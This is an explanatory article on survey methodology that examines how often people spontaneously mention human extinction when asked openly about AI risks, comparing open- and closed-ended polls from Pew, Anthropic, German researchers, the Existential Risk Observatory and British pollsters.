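# How often people mention extinction when asked openly about the risks of AI

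## What an unprompted mention measures

To find out whether people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, researchers can ask how much the idea concerns them, or ask what worries them about AI and see whether they mention extinction. The two methods give very different results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, interview 80,508 Claude users in December 2025, only 6.7% raised existential risk themselves, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Existential risk means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future.

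The first figure is about eleven times the second, but the ratio means little because the samples differ. The interviews covered Claude users in 159 countries, while the poll covered the American public nine months later, after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. Still, the low count probably isn't only a result of interviewing Claude users. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 American adults spoken questions about AI in the spring of 2026 and recorded whatever they said. Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation.

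### Questions, codes and bases

Respondents answer an open-ended question in their own words. For example, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" A closed-ended question gives respondents a list of answers to choose from. A pollster might ask how concerned they are about AI's threat to human survival, with four options from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all".

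An unprompted mention is a theme that a respondent raises in answer to an open-ended question, when neither the question nor a list of answers named it. For example, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that one of the AI researchers in the UCL survey answered with a rogue AI takeover and human extinction, though the question had hinted at neither. Closed-ended questions produce an agreement rate, such as the 73% above, which is the share of respondents who endorse a worry or statement that the pollster has put to them.

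Salience is how readily a subject comes to mind, as distinct from what a person thinks of it once asked. A nurse might think of wrong diagnoses whenever AI comes up in conversation, but of extinction only when a pollster mentions it. Extinction then has low salience for that nurse, however likely it seems on reflection.

To turn free-text answers into percentages, researchers assign each answer to a category, called a code. A complaint about deepfakes might go under the code "misinformation". Researchers then divide the number of answers under each code by the base, the number of respondents in the group they are describing. This step is easy to get wrong. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, a survey from June 2025, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks for society as high, and Pew asked that group for the main reason. In that group, 17% gave an answer about humans'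 ability to control AI, which is about 10% of all American adults (17% of 57%).

Offering a list of answers can change survey results substantially, even when the question stays the same. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a test from just after the 2008 presidential election, in which Pew asked people what one issue had mattered most to their vote. Some respondents heard five options and could volunteer another answer, while others heard no options. Of those who heard the list, 58% chose the economy, which was one of the options, compared with 35% of those who had to come up with their own answer. Only 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who didn't hear it.

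Whether a mention is unprompted is a matter of degree. *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (2025), a review of the method for economists by Haaland, Roth and colleagues, acknowledges that any question brings its own topic to mind. An open-ended question avoids only the further prompting that comes from a list of possible answers. Earlier questions can also prompt people. Pew Research Center warns that people who have just answered closed-ended questions on a topic are much more likely to mention the considerations in them when an open-ended question follows. If a survey asked about killer robots and then asked people openly about their worries, many would mention robots, but few of those mentions would be unprompted.

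### Believing, worrying, recalling and saying

A person can believe that AI might cause human extinction, find that worrying, think of it when somebody brings up AI, and choose to say it. These four things tend to go together, but any of them can happen without the next. Much of the confusion about AI polls comes from treating a measurement of one as a measurement of another.

The best-documented precedent is nuclear war. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. Respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, a Chicago sample put it at one in two, and about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. When asked directly what emotions a nuclear war brought to mind, people reported fear, terror and worry, but most seldom thought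 about it, and the typical adult worried little. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but most people did nothing beyond saying so. Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend with cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying, who is afraid when asked but otherwise goes on with normal life.

The AI figures show very nearly the same pattern. If one pollster in 1985 had asked Americans how much nuclear war frightened them, and another had asked what had been on their minds that week, their results would probably have differed as much as the AI results do now, though neither would have been wrong. The parallel has limits, since everybody in 1985 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and knew what a nuclear war was, whereas some respondents today may never have thought about how AI could kill anyone.

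Polling on AI provides direct evidence that people can think a risk is likely without making it a priority. *The Argument*, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between late May and early June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and also put AI in their top two. The headline's "don't care" overstates this result, because a voter can be quite frightened of AI and still rank issues such as prices and health care above it.

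People can also worry about extinction without thinking it likely. Far more people told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about a threat to survival than told *The Argument* that extinction was likely. The samples and dates differ, but the simplest reading is that many people worry about an outcome they think will probably not happen, as they do when they insure their houses.

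An open-ended question records only the last of the four things, what people say. Researchers have to infer the other three, and practical problems can make those inferences wrong. Haaland and colleagues point out that writing an answer takes more effort than ticking a box, that people typing on phones write less, and that people who skip such questions may differ systematically from those who answer. If someone has three worries but types only one, the other two are not counted. Others may think of extinction but not mention it because it sounds like a film plot.

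When someone brings up extinction unprompted, it is reasonable to infer that the subject matters to them. The political scientist John Geer used American political surveys to test an old suspicion among survey researchers that open-ended questions mostly favor articulate people. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer 1988) found that almost everyone answered, and that the few who did not seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer open-ended questions in general. A later experiment, reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer 1991), found that on balance the comments people volunteered reflected their important concerns. People who don't mention extinction may still care about it, because someone who answers "jobs" has given no opinion on extinction.

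Closed-ended questions have the opposite weakness, because they can record agreement with an idea that the respondent is hearing for the first time. Repass argues in *Measuring Issues* that voters answer pollsters' questions on issues where they have no attitude because they do not want to look uninformed. He estimates that on most issues at least half of respondents are guessing, and often 60–70%. Those estimates come from election surveys and should not be applied directly to AI polls, but the mechanism is plausible for a subject as remote as human extinction. Someone who has never connected AI with extinction can hear the question, think briefly, and say "somewhat concerned". That answer may be sincere, but the poll results do not distinguish it from a serious, long-standing fear.

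### Extinction, takeover and loss of control

Anyone counting mentions of "existential risk" must first decide what the term covers. Extinction, in which everyone dies, is the clearest case. Takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity against its will, whether or not people survive. Either can happen without the other. Terrorists might use AI to design a plague that kills everyone without any AI taking control, and an AI that seized power might leave people alive but powerless. "Loss of control" is a much broader label that covers takeover, weak regulation, technology that moves too fast, and people losing say over their own lives.

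Researchers define existential risk differently when they code answers. Anthropic's existential-risk code included AI that becomes uncontrollable or superintelligent as well as AI that causes extinction. In the UCL survey, Karanam coded related themes separately, with 3.4% of 3,718 answers under "existential risk", 4.0% under "alignment and control" (whether AI can be kept in line with human values), 2.0% under "advanced AI" and 1.0% under "disempowerment". One answer could have more than one code, so the share that touched on any of the four is between 4.0% and 10.4%. A writer could therefore choose a smaller or larger figure without misreporting any answers, by counting only "existential risk" or combining all four codes.

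Broad labels are the hardest to interpret. The 17% who told Pew Research Center about people's ability to control AI were not necessarily worried about a takeover. One man whose answer Pew prints under that heading thought society would be too slow to regulate the technology, which is a worry about legislatures. He may also fear a takeover, but the label wouldn't show that.

### Which way round the question runs

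A pollster can ask an open-ended question about the risks of AI and count how many people name extinction, or ask one about the causes of extinction and count how many name AI. Both questions produce unprompted mentions, but they measure different things.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of existential risk, uses the second approach. It asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next hundred years. In its latest survey, from 2026, 34% of 300 American respondents named AI or something similar, such as robots. That is roughly five times the share of Claude users who raised existential risk, and ten times the share of UCL's AI researchers whose answers were coded as existential risk.

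Most of the gap probably comes from what each question leaves people to supply. A person asked about the dangers of AI can think of dozens, including job losses, scams, loss of privacy and bad homework, and may not mention extinction. A person asked about the causes of extinction has only a handful to choose from, such as nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic, an asteroid and perhaps AI. That person has three places to fill, and the pollster has already mentioned extinction. Because respondents only rank the causes, they can also put AI third while thinking that extinction from any cause is next to impossible. The 34% is therefore some evidence of how firmly people associate AI with the end of humanity, but it does not show that a third of Americans have the subject on their minds.

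Experiments on climate change show how strong this kind of effect can be. For decades American pollsters have asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and in the late 2000s almost nobody named global warming. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011), Yeager, Larson and colleagues suspected that the wording was responsible. In September 2009 they randomly assigned about 900 American adults to one of four versions of the question and counted the first problem each person named.

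| Version of the question | Named global warming or the environment | Named the economy or unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 1% | 49% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 7% | 32% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 14% | 21% |
| Most serious problem facing the world in the future if nobody stops it | 25% | 10% |

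Respondents were assigned a version at random, so differences between the groups' opinions cannot plausibly explain a rise from 1% to 25%. Mentions of the economy fell as mentions of the environment rose. A telephone survey that November found much the same, with mentions of the environment rising from 2% under the traditional wording to 21% under the final one. It would have been a bad mistake to take the 1% as proof that Americans did not care about the climate.

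The 25% and the 1% are equally valid, though, because people were answering different questions. Yeager and colleagues added the condition about nobody stopping the problem to draw out dangers that people expect the world to avert, so a person who names such a danger may be fairly relaxed about it. Wording must matter in the same way for AI. People will mention work and school when asked how the technology is affecting their lives, but other things when asked about the next hundred years.

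A published percentage for unprompted mentions of extinction depends on the form and direction of the question, who was asked, and how the answers were coded. Readers and journalists also make choices when they compare that percentage with an agreement rate from another survey, explain the gap, and draw a conclusion about what the public thinks.

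## Asking people what worries them about AI

Researchers have asked quite different questions to get people to describe their worries about AI in their own words. Pew Research Center asked Americans to rate AI's risks, then asked those who gave a high rating for their main reason. Anthropic asked Claude users about any way AI could develop that would go against their hopes or values. For *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?* (2022), Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović asked people in Germany to name up to three AI issues that had concerned them recently. None of these questions mentioned extinction, and it ranked far from the top in the answers to each. But the wordings differ too much for the percentages to be compared directly.

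### The main reason for a rating

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 American adults, conducted from June 9 to 15, 2025, nearly all of it online. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses and weights the answers to match the adult population. All respondents rated the risks of AI for society, and 25% chose "very high" and 32% "high", the 57% mentioned earlier. Another 26% chose "medium", about 6% chose one of the two low ratings, and 11% were not sure.

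Pew then asked people who had picked a high rating to explain it, but only in a random half of the sample. It asked the other half about benefits instead. That left 1,515 people, and those online typed the main reason for their rating into a box with no length limit. One answer could count under several codes, so the percentages sum to more than 100. Pew Research Center (2025) published the full list.

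| Main reason for rating AI's risks high | Share of the 1,515 | Narrower codes |
|---|---|---|
| Eroded human abilities and connections | 27% | Dependence, laziness or less thinking 22%; harm to education and art 4%; people becoming less human 3%; lost social connection 2%; less creativity 1% |
| Less accurate information | 18% | Hard to tell what is real 11%; misinformation 6%; AI mistakes 3% |
| Human control of AI | 17% | AI taking over 9%; no control over AI 8% |
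| Scams, hacking and other bad uses | 11% | |
| Job loss | 9% | |
| Distrust of AI or tech companies | 9% | AI is unproven 6%; tech companies 2%; the data used 1% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | Privacy and security 3%; safety 2% |
| Unknown interaction with AI | 2% | |
| Harm to the environment | 2% | |
| Inequality | 2% | |
| General dislike of AI | 1% | |
| Other | 6% | |
| Unclear | 4% | |
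| No answer | 16% | |

The most common worry, by a wide margin, was that AI would erode people's abilities. Pew Research Center quotes a schoolteacher who wanted children to develop their own curiosity and critical thinking. Only 9% mentioned job loss, although it was among the most common worries in Slingshot Strategies' spoken interviews with Americans the following spring. The order of answers with similar percentages in the table means little, since groups of about 1,500 in this survey have a margin of error of roughly 3 points.

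Pew's published categories don't include extinction. The closest is "AI taking over", at 9%. An answer such as "it will kill us all" could have been coded there, under "safety", or under "other", and we can't tell which from the published categories. Pew's coders separately listed reasons that only 1% of people gave, such as distrust of the data used, so they would probably have listed human extinction too if many people had explicitly mentioned it. Explicit mentions were therefore either rare or close enough to a takeover that the coders saw no need to separate them.

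In the other half of the sample, 421 people who had rated AI's benefits as low gave their main reason for that rating. Eroded abilities again came first, at 32%, but control fell to 7% and "AI taking over" to 4%. This suggests that framing matters, but the wording can't explain the whole drop, because these were different people with a different complaint. It makes sense that a takeover comes to mind more readily as a reason to call AI dangerous than as a reason to call its benefits small.

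### From the group to the whole public

The percentages in the table cover only the 57% of adults who had already called AI's risks high. The 9% of this group who mentioned a takeover make up about 5% of all adults, as do the 9% who mentioned jobs.

Even the converted figure counts only adults who rated the risks high *and* gave that reason. Pew did not ask the other 43% about their worries, and some of them surely have some. A person can rate AI's risks as medium and still think of a takeover first. If nobody in that 43% would have mentioned a takeover, the share for all adults is 5%. If they would have mentioned it as often as the more worried group did, the share is 9%. The true share is probably somewhere in between. For control as a whole, the same reasoning gives a range of 10% to 17%, so a journalist who writes that 17% of Americans worry about controlling AI is using the top of that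 range.

Blank answers cause a smaller version of the same problem. Pew included the 16% who gave no answer when calculating its percentages. Leaving them out would raise the share for control from 17% to 20% and the share for takeover from 9% to 11%. Either method is defensible if the writer states which one they used.

*AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports a Pew survey of 10,260 American adults from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned, and then asked for the main reason. Among the 37% who were more concerned than excited, 19% mentioned job loss, 16% privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 12% the loss of human connection and human qualities. Another 8% mentioned AI becoming too powerful, 8% deliberate misuse, 7% overreliance and 6% the technology's flaws.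 A fifth of the group gave no answer. These percentages are shares of the more concerned group, so comparing them with shares of all adults could make a difference in base look like a change of opinion.

| Survey and group | Theme | Share of the group | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, more concerned than excited (37% of adults) | Job loss | 19% | 7% |
| 2021, same group | AI becoming too powerful | 8% | 3% |
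| 2025, rated AI's risks high (57% of adults) | Job loss | 9% | 5% |
| 2025, same group | AI taking over | 9% | 5% |
| 2025, same group | Human control of AI, including takeover | 17% | 10% |

The share of all adults who mentioned job loss fell from 7% in 2021 to 5% in 2025, although comparing the two published figures would give a drop of about half. Even the smaller drop may come from the change in wording, since the 2021 question was about daily life and the 2025 question was about risks to society. The rise from "too powerful" to "taking over" may have the same cause. The 2021 figures also leave out the 45% of adults who were equally concerned and excited, many of whom must have been worried.

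Pew's closed-ended questions give no sign that Americans have become less worried about AI's effect on jobs. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, August 2026) reports that in a late June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Pew has released only two questions from that survey, both closed-ended, and lists others as held back. The results so far therefore can't show whether more Americans would now bring up a takeover on their own.

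### Any worry at all

Anthropic gave people much more room to answer. For its 80,508 interviews, it invited everyone with a Claude account over one week. Researchers set the main questions, and Claude chose follow-up questions based on the answers. Claude first asked about hopes, including what AI would do for people if they could wave a magic wand. It asked about worries later, with a question about whether there were "any ways in which AI could be developed" that went against their vision or values.

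People raised 2.3 distinct concerns on average, and about 11% raised none, often because they saw AI as a neutral tool like electricity. Claude sorted the concerns into categories, and one answer could fall into several. The table below lists all 13 of Anthropic's main categories beside the nearest codes from Pew Research Center. The matches are approximate because each team defined its own codes.

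| Concern in the interviews | Claude users | Nearest code in Pew's 2025 survey | Americans who rated AI's risks high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | AI mistakes | 3% |
| Jobs and economy | 22.3% | Job loss | 9% |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | No control over AI | 8% |
| Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% | Dependence, laziness or less thinking | 22% |
| Governance | 14.7% | None | |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | Misinformation | 6% |
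| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% | Privacy and security | 3% |
| Malicious use | 13.0% | Scams, hacking and other bad uses | 11% |
| Meaning and creativity | 11.7% | Less creativity | 1% |
| Overrestriction | 11.7% | None | |
| Wellbeing and dependency | 11.2% | Lost social connection | 2% |
| Sycophancy (AI that is too agreeable) | 10.8% | None | |
| Existential risk | 6.7% | AI taking over | 9% |

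Most of the figures are higher for the Claude users, as one would expect when people can name as many worries as they like. Existential risk is one of only two exceptions. It came last of the 13 even though people could mention it without leaving out another worry. That ranking makes it look slightly worse than it is, because Anthropic's main list left out some well-known subjects that came up less often, including bias and discrimination (5%), environmental costs (4%) and harm to children and vulnerable groups (3%).

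The difference between the existential risk and takeover figures also mostly disappears when both are percentages of a whole sample. Pew's 9% corresponds to between 5% and 9% of all adults, and 6.7% is near the middle of that range. Some of the agreement must be luck, because the two studies asked very different people very different questions. But they give little evidence that Claude users and ordinary Americans differ greatly in how preoccupied they are with the subject.

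The largest difference is in concern about unreliability, which is nine times as common among the Claude users. People who use a chatbot every day run into its mistakes. In a separate analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic found that 79% of those who complained that unreliable AI got in the way of good decisions had experienced this themselves. Complaints about overrestriction and sycophancy also come mostly from users. Nobody has firsthand experience of human extinction, so people are less likely to bring it up when the conversation is about a product they use.

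Respondents selected themselves, first by using Claude and then by agreeing to an interview. People who avoid AI because it frightens them are missing, which probably lowers the count for existential risk. But Claude's users include many software engineers and others who follow AI closely, and they are more likely than most people to have encountered the argument that AI could kill everyone. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. The enormous sample reduces random error but doesn't correct either bias.

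The 6.7% also depends on the mix of countries, because it is an average over the places where people use Claude. Nearly half of the respondents came from North America and Western Europe. Existential risk tended to come up less in Africa, much of Asia, and South and Central America, and 18% of respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Anthropic has since polled the American public separately, which avoids this problem.

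The effect of asking about hopes first is harder to assess. Each person described something they wanted from AI, and the interviewer then asked about worries by asking what would go against it. Someone who has just wished for help with paperwork will naturally think of errors in the paperwork. Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have kept people's attention on the positive, and that people may have put in less effort late in the interview.

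Anthropic argues that the order of the questions can't explain everything. People who valued a benefit of AI, such as emotional support, were also more likely to fear the matching harm, such as dependence, and the strength of that link varied from 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce. Anthropic says the link should have been about equally strong everywhere if the interview's structure had created it. This is a fair defense of the finding that hopes and fears go together, but it doesn't show how many people would have mentioned extinction if the interviewer had started with fears. A split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of the sample get different versions of a survey, could settle that cheaply.

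### Recent concerns, up to three

The German surveys came closest to measuring salience in the strict sense. Between May 2020 and April 2021, Kieslich and colleagues ran 15 surveys of about 1,000 people each, 14,988 in all. They asked which AI issues "have been of most concern to you personally" recently, and respondents could type up to three. The researchers wanted people to be able to answer that nothing about AI concerned them, and deliberately avoided asking about problems.

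More than half of respondents (51.4%) said they had not been concerned with AI at all. Another 5.1% preferred not to answer, and 2.0% did not know the term. Among the 41.5% who named something, two-thirds named an application. Self-driving cars and other transport had the most mentions, with 2,087, followed by medicine with 997 and smart homes with 587. Work and jobs had 456 mentions, control of AI 262, surveillance 185 and the military 98. None of the codebook's 49 narrower codes was for takeover or extinction.

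Control therefore came up among about 4% of the people who named an issue and fewer than 2% of everyone in the surveys. Both figures are far below Pew's 17%, but the questions were very different. Respondents were reporting what had occupied them, pleasant or unpleasant, so a German who typed "self-driving cars" may have been looking forward to them. They were also answering during a pandemic, when few people had ever talked to a chatbot. An earlier closed-ended survey by some of the same researchers found that Germans regarded loss of control as one of AI's major ethical challenges when asked about it.

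Kieslich and colleagues placed their questions in a general survey alongside unrelated topics, so people did not choose to take part because AI interested them. That probably largely explains why half of the Germans had nothing to report, compared with a ninth of the Claude users. A survey about AI that draws people who like talking about it can make the subject seem more present in ordinary life than it is. The German result is also more than five years old, which is too old to describe Germany today.

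### Choices in writing the question

The number of answers each person gives matters most for worries that people hold but don't put first. University College London's survey of AI researchers asked what worried them most, and Pew asked people for their main reason. Both wordings encourage people to give one answer.

Giving people room for several answers seems to draw out few extra worries. Judging by Pew's shares, people who gave a usable answer mentioned about 1.4 themes each, even though Pew had asked for only one reason. The German respondents had space for three answers, but those who named anything gave only 1.5 on average, and about two-thirds of them stopped after the first. It is probably best to allow several answers, record their order, and publish both the share who named extinction first and the share who named it at all.

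Earlier questions in a survey can affect which worries people mention. Pew Research Center (2025) first asked people how important it was to be able to tell AI-made pictures, video and text from human work, and how confident they were that they could. It then asked how much control they had over AI in their own lives and whether they wanted more. Just before the ratings, it asked how concerned they were that people's ability to do things on their own would get worse. The three most common themes in the open answers were lost abilities, unreliable information and control.

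Those subjects might have come up anyway, since Pew presumably chose them because people care about them. But Pew itself warns, in its advice on writing surveys, that earlier questions can influence later answers, and neither job loss nor extinction had come up earlier in the questionnaire. So the 9% for job loss may well be too low, as may any count of people who had extinction in mind. Asking the open question before any closed ones would remove this doubt, but it would also produce more vague answers, because some people need a moment to think about what AI is before they can say what worries them.

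A pollster also has to decide whom to ask. Asking only people who have already expressed concern saves money and avoids puzzling those who have none, but it leaves out a large group and produces percentages that must be converted to describe the whole sample. Even without this filter, the make-up of the sample matters. Kieslich and colleagues found that each extra point on a five-point scale of interest in AI multiplied the odds of naming any issue by 3.8, after adjusting for age, gender, income and education. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that, among Claude users, people early in their careers and those in jobs more exposed to AI worry more about losing work. Jobs would rank higher among the concerns of young programmers than among those of pensioners, and the ranking of extinction might differ too. Asking everyone, and publishing results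 for both the whole sample and the worried part of it, avoids most of these problems.

The last decision is whether to probe, or follow up an answer with another question. Probing can change what people appear to want. Many people in Anthropic's interviews first mentioned productivity, but when the interviewer asked why they wanted it, some turned out to want more time with their families. Probing could also uncover the worry behind a first answer. Someone who writes "AI is moving too fast" might mean that schools can't keep up or that nobody will be able to switch AI off, and a single follow-up question would usually clarify which.

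A follow-up question can suggest the answer. "Anything else?" and "What do you mean by that?" add detail without suggesting a theme. "What is the worst that could happen?" will bring up extinction far more often, but because it asks for a catastrophe, a pollster who counts the replies as unprompted mentions overstates how readily people think of extinction.

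## Asking people what could cause human extinction

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to name likely causes of human extinction, and the share who mention AI has risen from 7% to 34%. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked a larger and better balanced British sample nearly the same question, and 9% mentioned AI. Mentions of AI have almost certainly become more common among the kind of Americans who take the Observatory's surveys. But the Observatory describes the 34% as the share of the public who are "aware" of the risk, which its question can't establish.

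### Five surveys of Americans

The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", starting with the most probable. It counts people as aware if they put AI in any of the three places, and unaware otherwise. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. The Observatory recruits adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

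The fourth result, in the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, dates from late December 2025. The fifth, apparently the latest, was published by August 19, 2026, in the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory gives no fieldwork dates for the fifth result, but it presents the figure as current when it was published and suggests that "the rogue AI summer" helped cause the rise, so people probably answered that summer.

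The Existential Risk Observatory gives its sample size as 300, but its first two samples were probably a little larger. Its *AI X-risk in the News* reports that 12.3% of 350 American respondents mentioned AI in April 2023. The December 2022 figure, 6.9% before rounding, also fits a sample of 350 better than one of 300. The ranges below therefore assume 350 people in each of those two surveys and 300 in the others.

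| Wave | Named AI | 95% range | Change since previous wave | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 4% to 10% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 9% to 16% | +5 points | +1 to +10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 11% to 19% | +3 points | −3 to +8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 19% to 29% | +9 points | +3 to +15 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | 29% to 39% | +10 points | +3 to +17 |

The ranges show how far chance could move each result if the Observatory had drawn its respondents at random. For a share p among n people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. For the latest wave, the standard error is √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 5 points either way.

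A change between two waves is less certain than the result of either wave, because both contain error. The standard error of the December 2025 result is 2.5 points, and combining it with the other wave's 2.7 points gives √(2.7² + 2.5²), or 3.7 points. The margin of error for the change is then about 7 points, so the 10-point rise could be as small as 3 points or as large as 17. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, but the survey gives only a rough estimate of its size.

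Of the four changes in the series, only the one from 2023 to 2024 could easily be due to sampling error. The rise over the whole period is 27 points, with a range of 21 to 33, which is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain.

The Observatory also claims in its latest headline that "the curve is steepening", but the evidence for this is much weaker. Mentions rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. The same kind of calculation gives a 95% range of roughly −0.3 to +1.9 points a month for the difference, so the pace may not have changed. Below the headline, the Observatory calls this conclusion speculative because it has so few data points. In 2023, it wrongly described the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178% instead of 78%.

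### Errors that the margin leaves out

All these ranges assume a random sample of American adults, but Prolific's users sign up for the site themselves. In a comment on an early study in the series, Peter Wildeford warned that they are "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory's figures are unweighted. Weighting can correct some of this skew, but not all of it, because people who answer surveys for money may differ from other adults in ways the census doesn't record.

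If Prolific's users always named AI 5 percentage points more often than other Americans, every wave would be 5 points too high, but the measured rise would be correct. The bias may not have stayed constant, though. People who do paid online tasks in their spare time may follow AI more closely than most, and that gap could have widened as news about AI grew. In that case, the series would overstate the rise too.

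Careless answers add another error of unknown size. The Existential Risk Observatory acknowledges that some participants don't take all the questions seriously and some plainly contradict themselves, so it doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. That seems right, and is a good reason to avoid the headline's phrase "34% of the US public".

### What one article or video does to the answers

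The first two waves were by-products of experiments on the news media. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first experiment, which Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory ran with 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Participants listed three likely causes of human extinction, read an article or watched a video about the dangers of AI, and then answered again. One group watched a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, and another watched one by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

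Before they saw anything, 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch listed AI as a possible cause of human extinction, according to Elsey and Moss. The gap probably doesn't reflect a real difference between the two countries. Three of the ten items were in Dutch, which suggests about 150 Dutch respondents, and a 4-point gap could easily arise by chance in a sample that small.

Afterward, an average of 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher. The figure ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

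The experiment had no comparison group that read about something else. People who have just watched a video about AI killing everyone can guess what the researcher is looking for when they are asked the same question about extinction again, so some of the 40% may have given the answer they thought was wanted without being persuaded. Georgiadis also did not measure how long the effect lasted, though Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

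The groups of 50 in the April 2023 experiment were too small to establish much. After reading an article from *The Economist*, 52% of the group ranked AI higher as a possible cause of extinction, compared with about 30% in the groups that saw Fox News items. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more effect, since over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, but only about 58% trusted Fox News. But with 50 people, the 52% figure has a margin of error of 14 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point gap between *The Economist* and a Fox News group runs from about 3 to 41 points. Even that interval overstates the evidence for a difference, because it compares the group with the highest percentage out of seven with one of the lowest.

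Still, the experiments show that a few minutes of reading can change what people list. In the later waves, nobody controls what respondents have read that week. If the Observatory ran a survey just after a big story about AI, its count would probably be higher than a month later. Because the waves are many months apart, nobody can tell such a brief jump from a lasting change.

### The British survey

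Elsey and Moss work for Rethink Priorities, a research group that often runs polls on AI. Between July 31 and August 2, 2024, they asked adults in Great Britain to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". They recruited people through Prolific, kept 1,452 responses after quality checks, and weighted them by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in that year's general election. People learned the survey's topic only after entering it, so they can't have joined because of an interest in extinction. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and a person checked the results.

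Climate change came first, at 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes at 25%. Natural disasters were at 10% and AI was at 9%. If war of any kind is combined with weapons of mass destruction, the combined category leads at 75%.

The British figure of 9% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, or somewhat more after weighting. In the Observatory's American wave a few months earlier, 15% named AI, with a range of 11% to 19%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the countries. Americans may really have connected AI with extinction more often. But the weighting may also have lowered the British figure, and the Observatory counted "computers" as AI, which may have raised the American one.

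Elsey and Moss found no clear difference between men and women in mentions of AI. Their most surprising result was that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party that had not raised concerns about AI in its manifesto, tended to mention it most. They advise caution about this result, but it is probably because, as they suggest, Reform voters were much less likely to list climate change, which left room in their answers for another cause.

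### The same question with a list of answers

The polling firm YouGov has asked Britons a similar question, but with a list of answers to choose from. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence…* (2023) reports that 17% picked "robots/artificial intelligence" and 38% picked climate change when they could choose up to three causes of extinction. The figure for robots/AI had been 5% in 2016 and 7% in early 2022.

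The share of people naming climate change was 20 points higher in the open-ended survey than with YouGov's list, while the share naming AI was lower by nearly half. The rise for climate change seems to be almost entirely because people gave more answers. In the open-ended survey, 1,302 of the 1,452 respondents named exactly three causes, whereas YouGov's respondents could stop at one or say they didn't know. In the full results for the same YouGov question in January 2022, the choices add up to 203%, or about two per person (YouGov, 2022). Elsey and Moss infer that most people also chose two in 2023.

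When people give three answers instead of two, most causes get a higher percentage even if opinions are the same. Multiplying the open-ended results by two-thirds roughly corrects for this.

| Cause of extinction | Open-ended question, 2024 | The same, scaled to two answers each | YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 39% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons (nuclear war in YouGov's list) | 42% | 28% | 55% |
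| Pandemics | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 17% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 6% | 17% |

The gap for climate change disappears, and the gaps for pandemics and asteroids become small. Nuclear weapons still look low, largely because Elsey and Moss coded people who wrote only "war" separately. Their combined category for war and weapons of mass destruction, scaled the same way, comes to 50%, close to YouGov's 55%.

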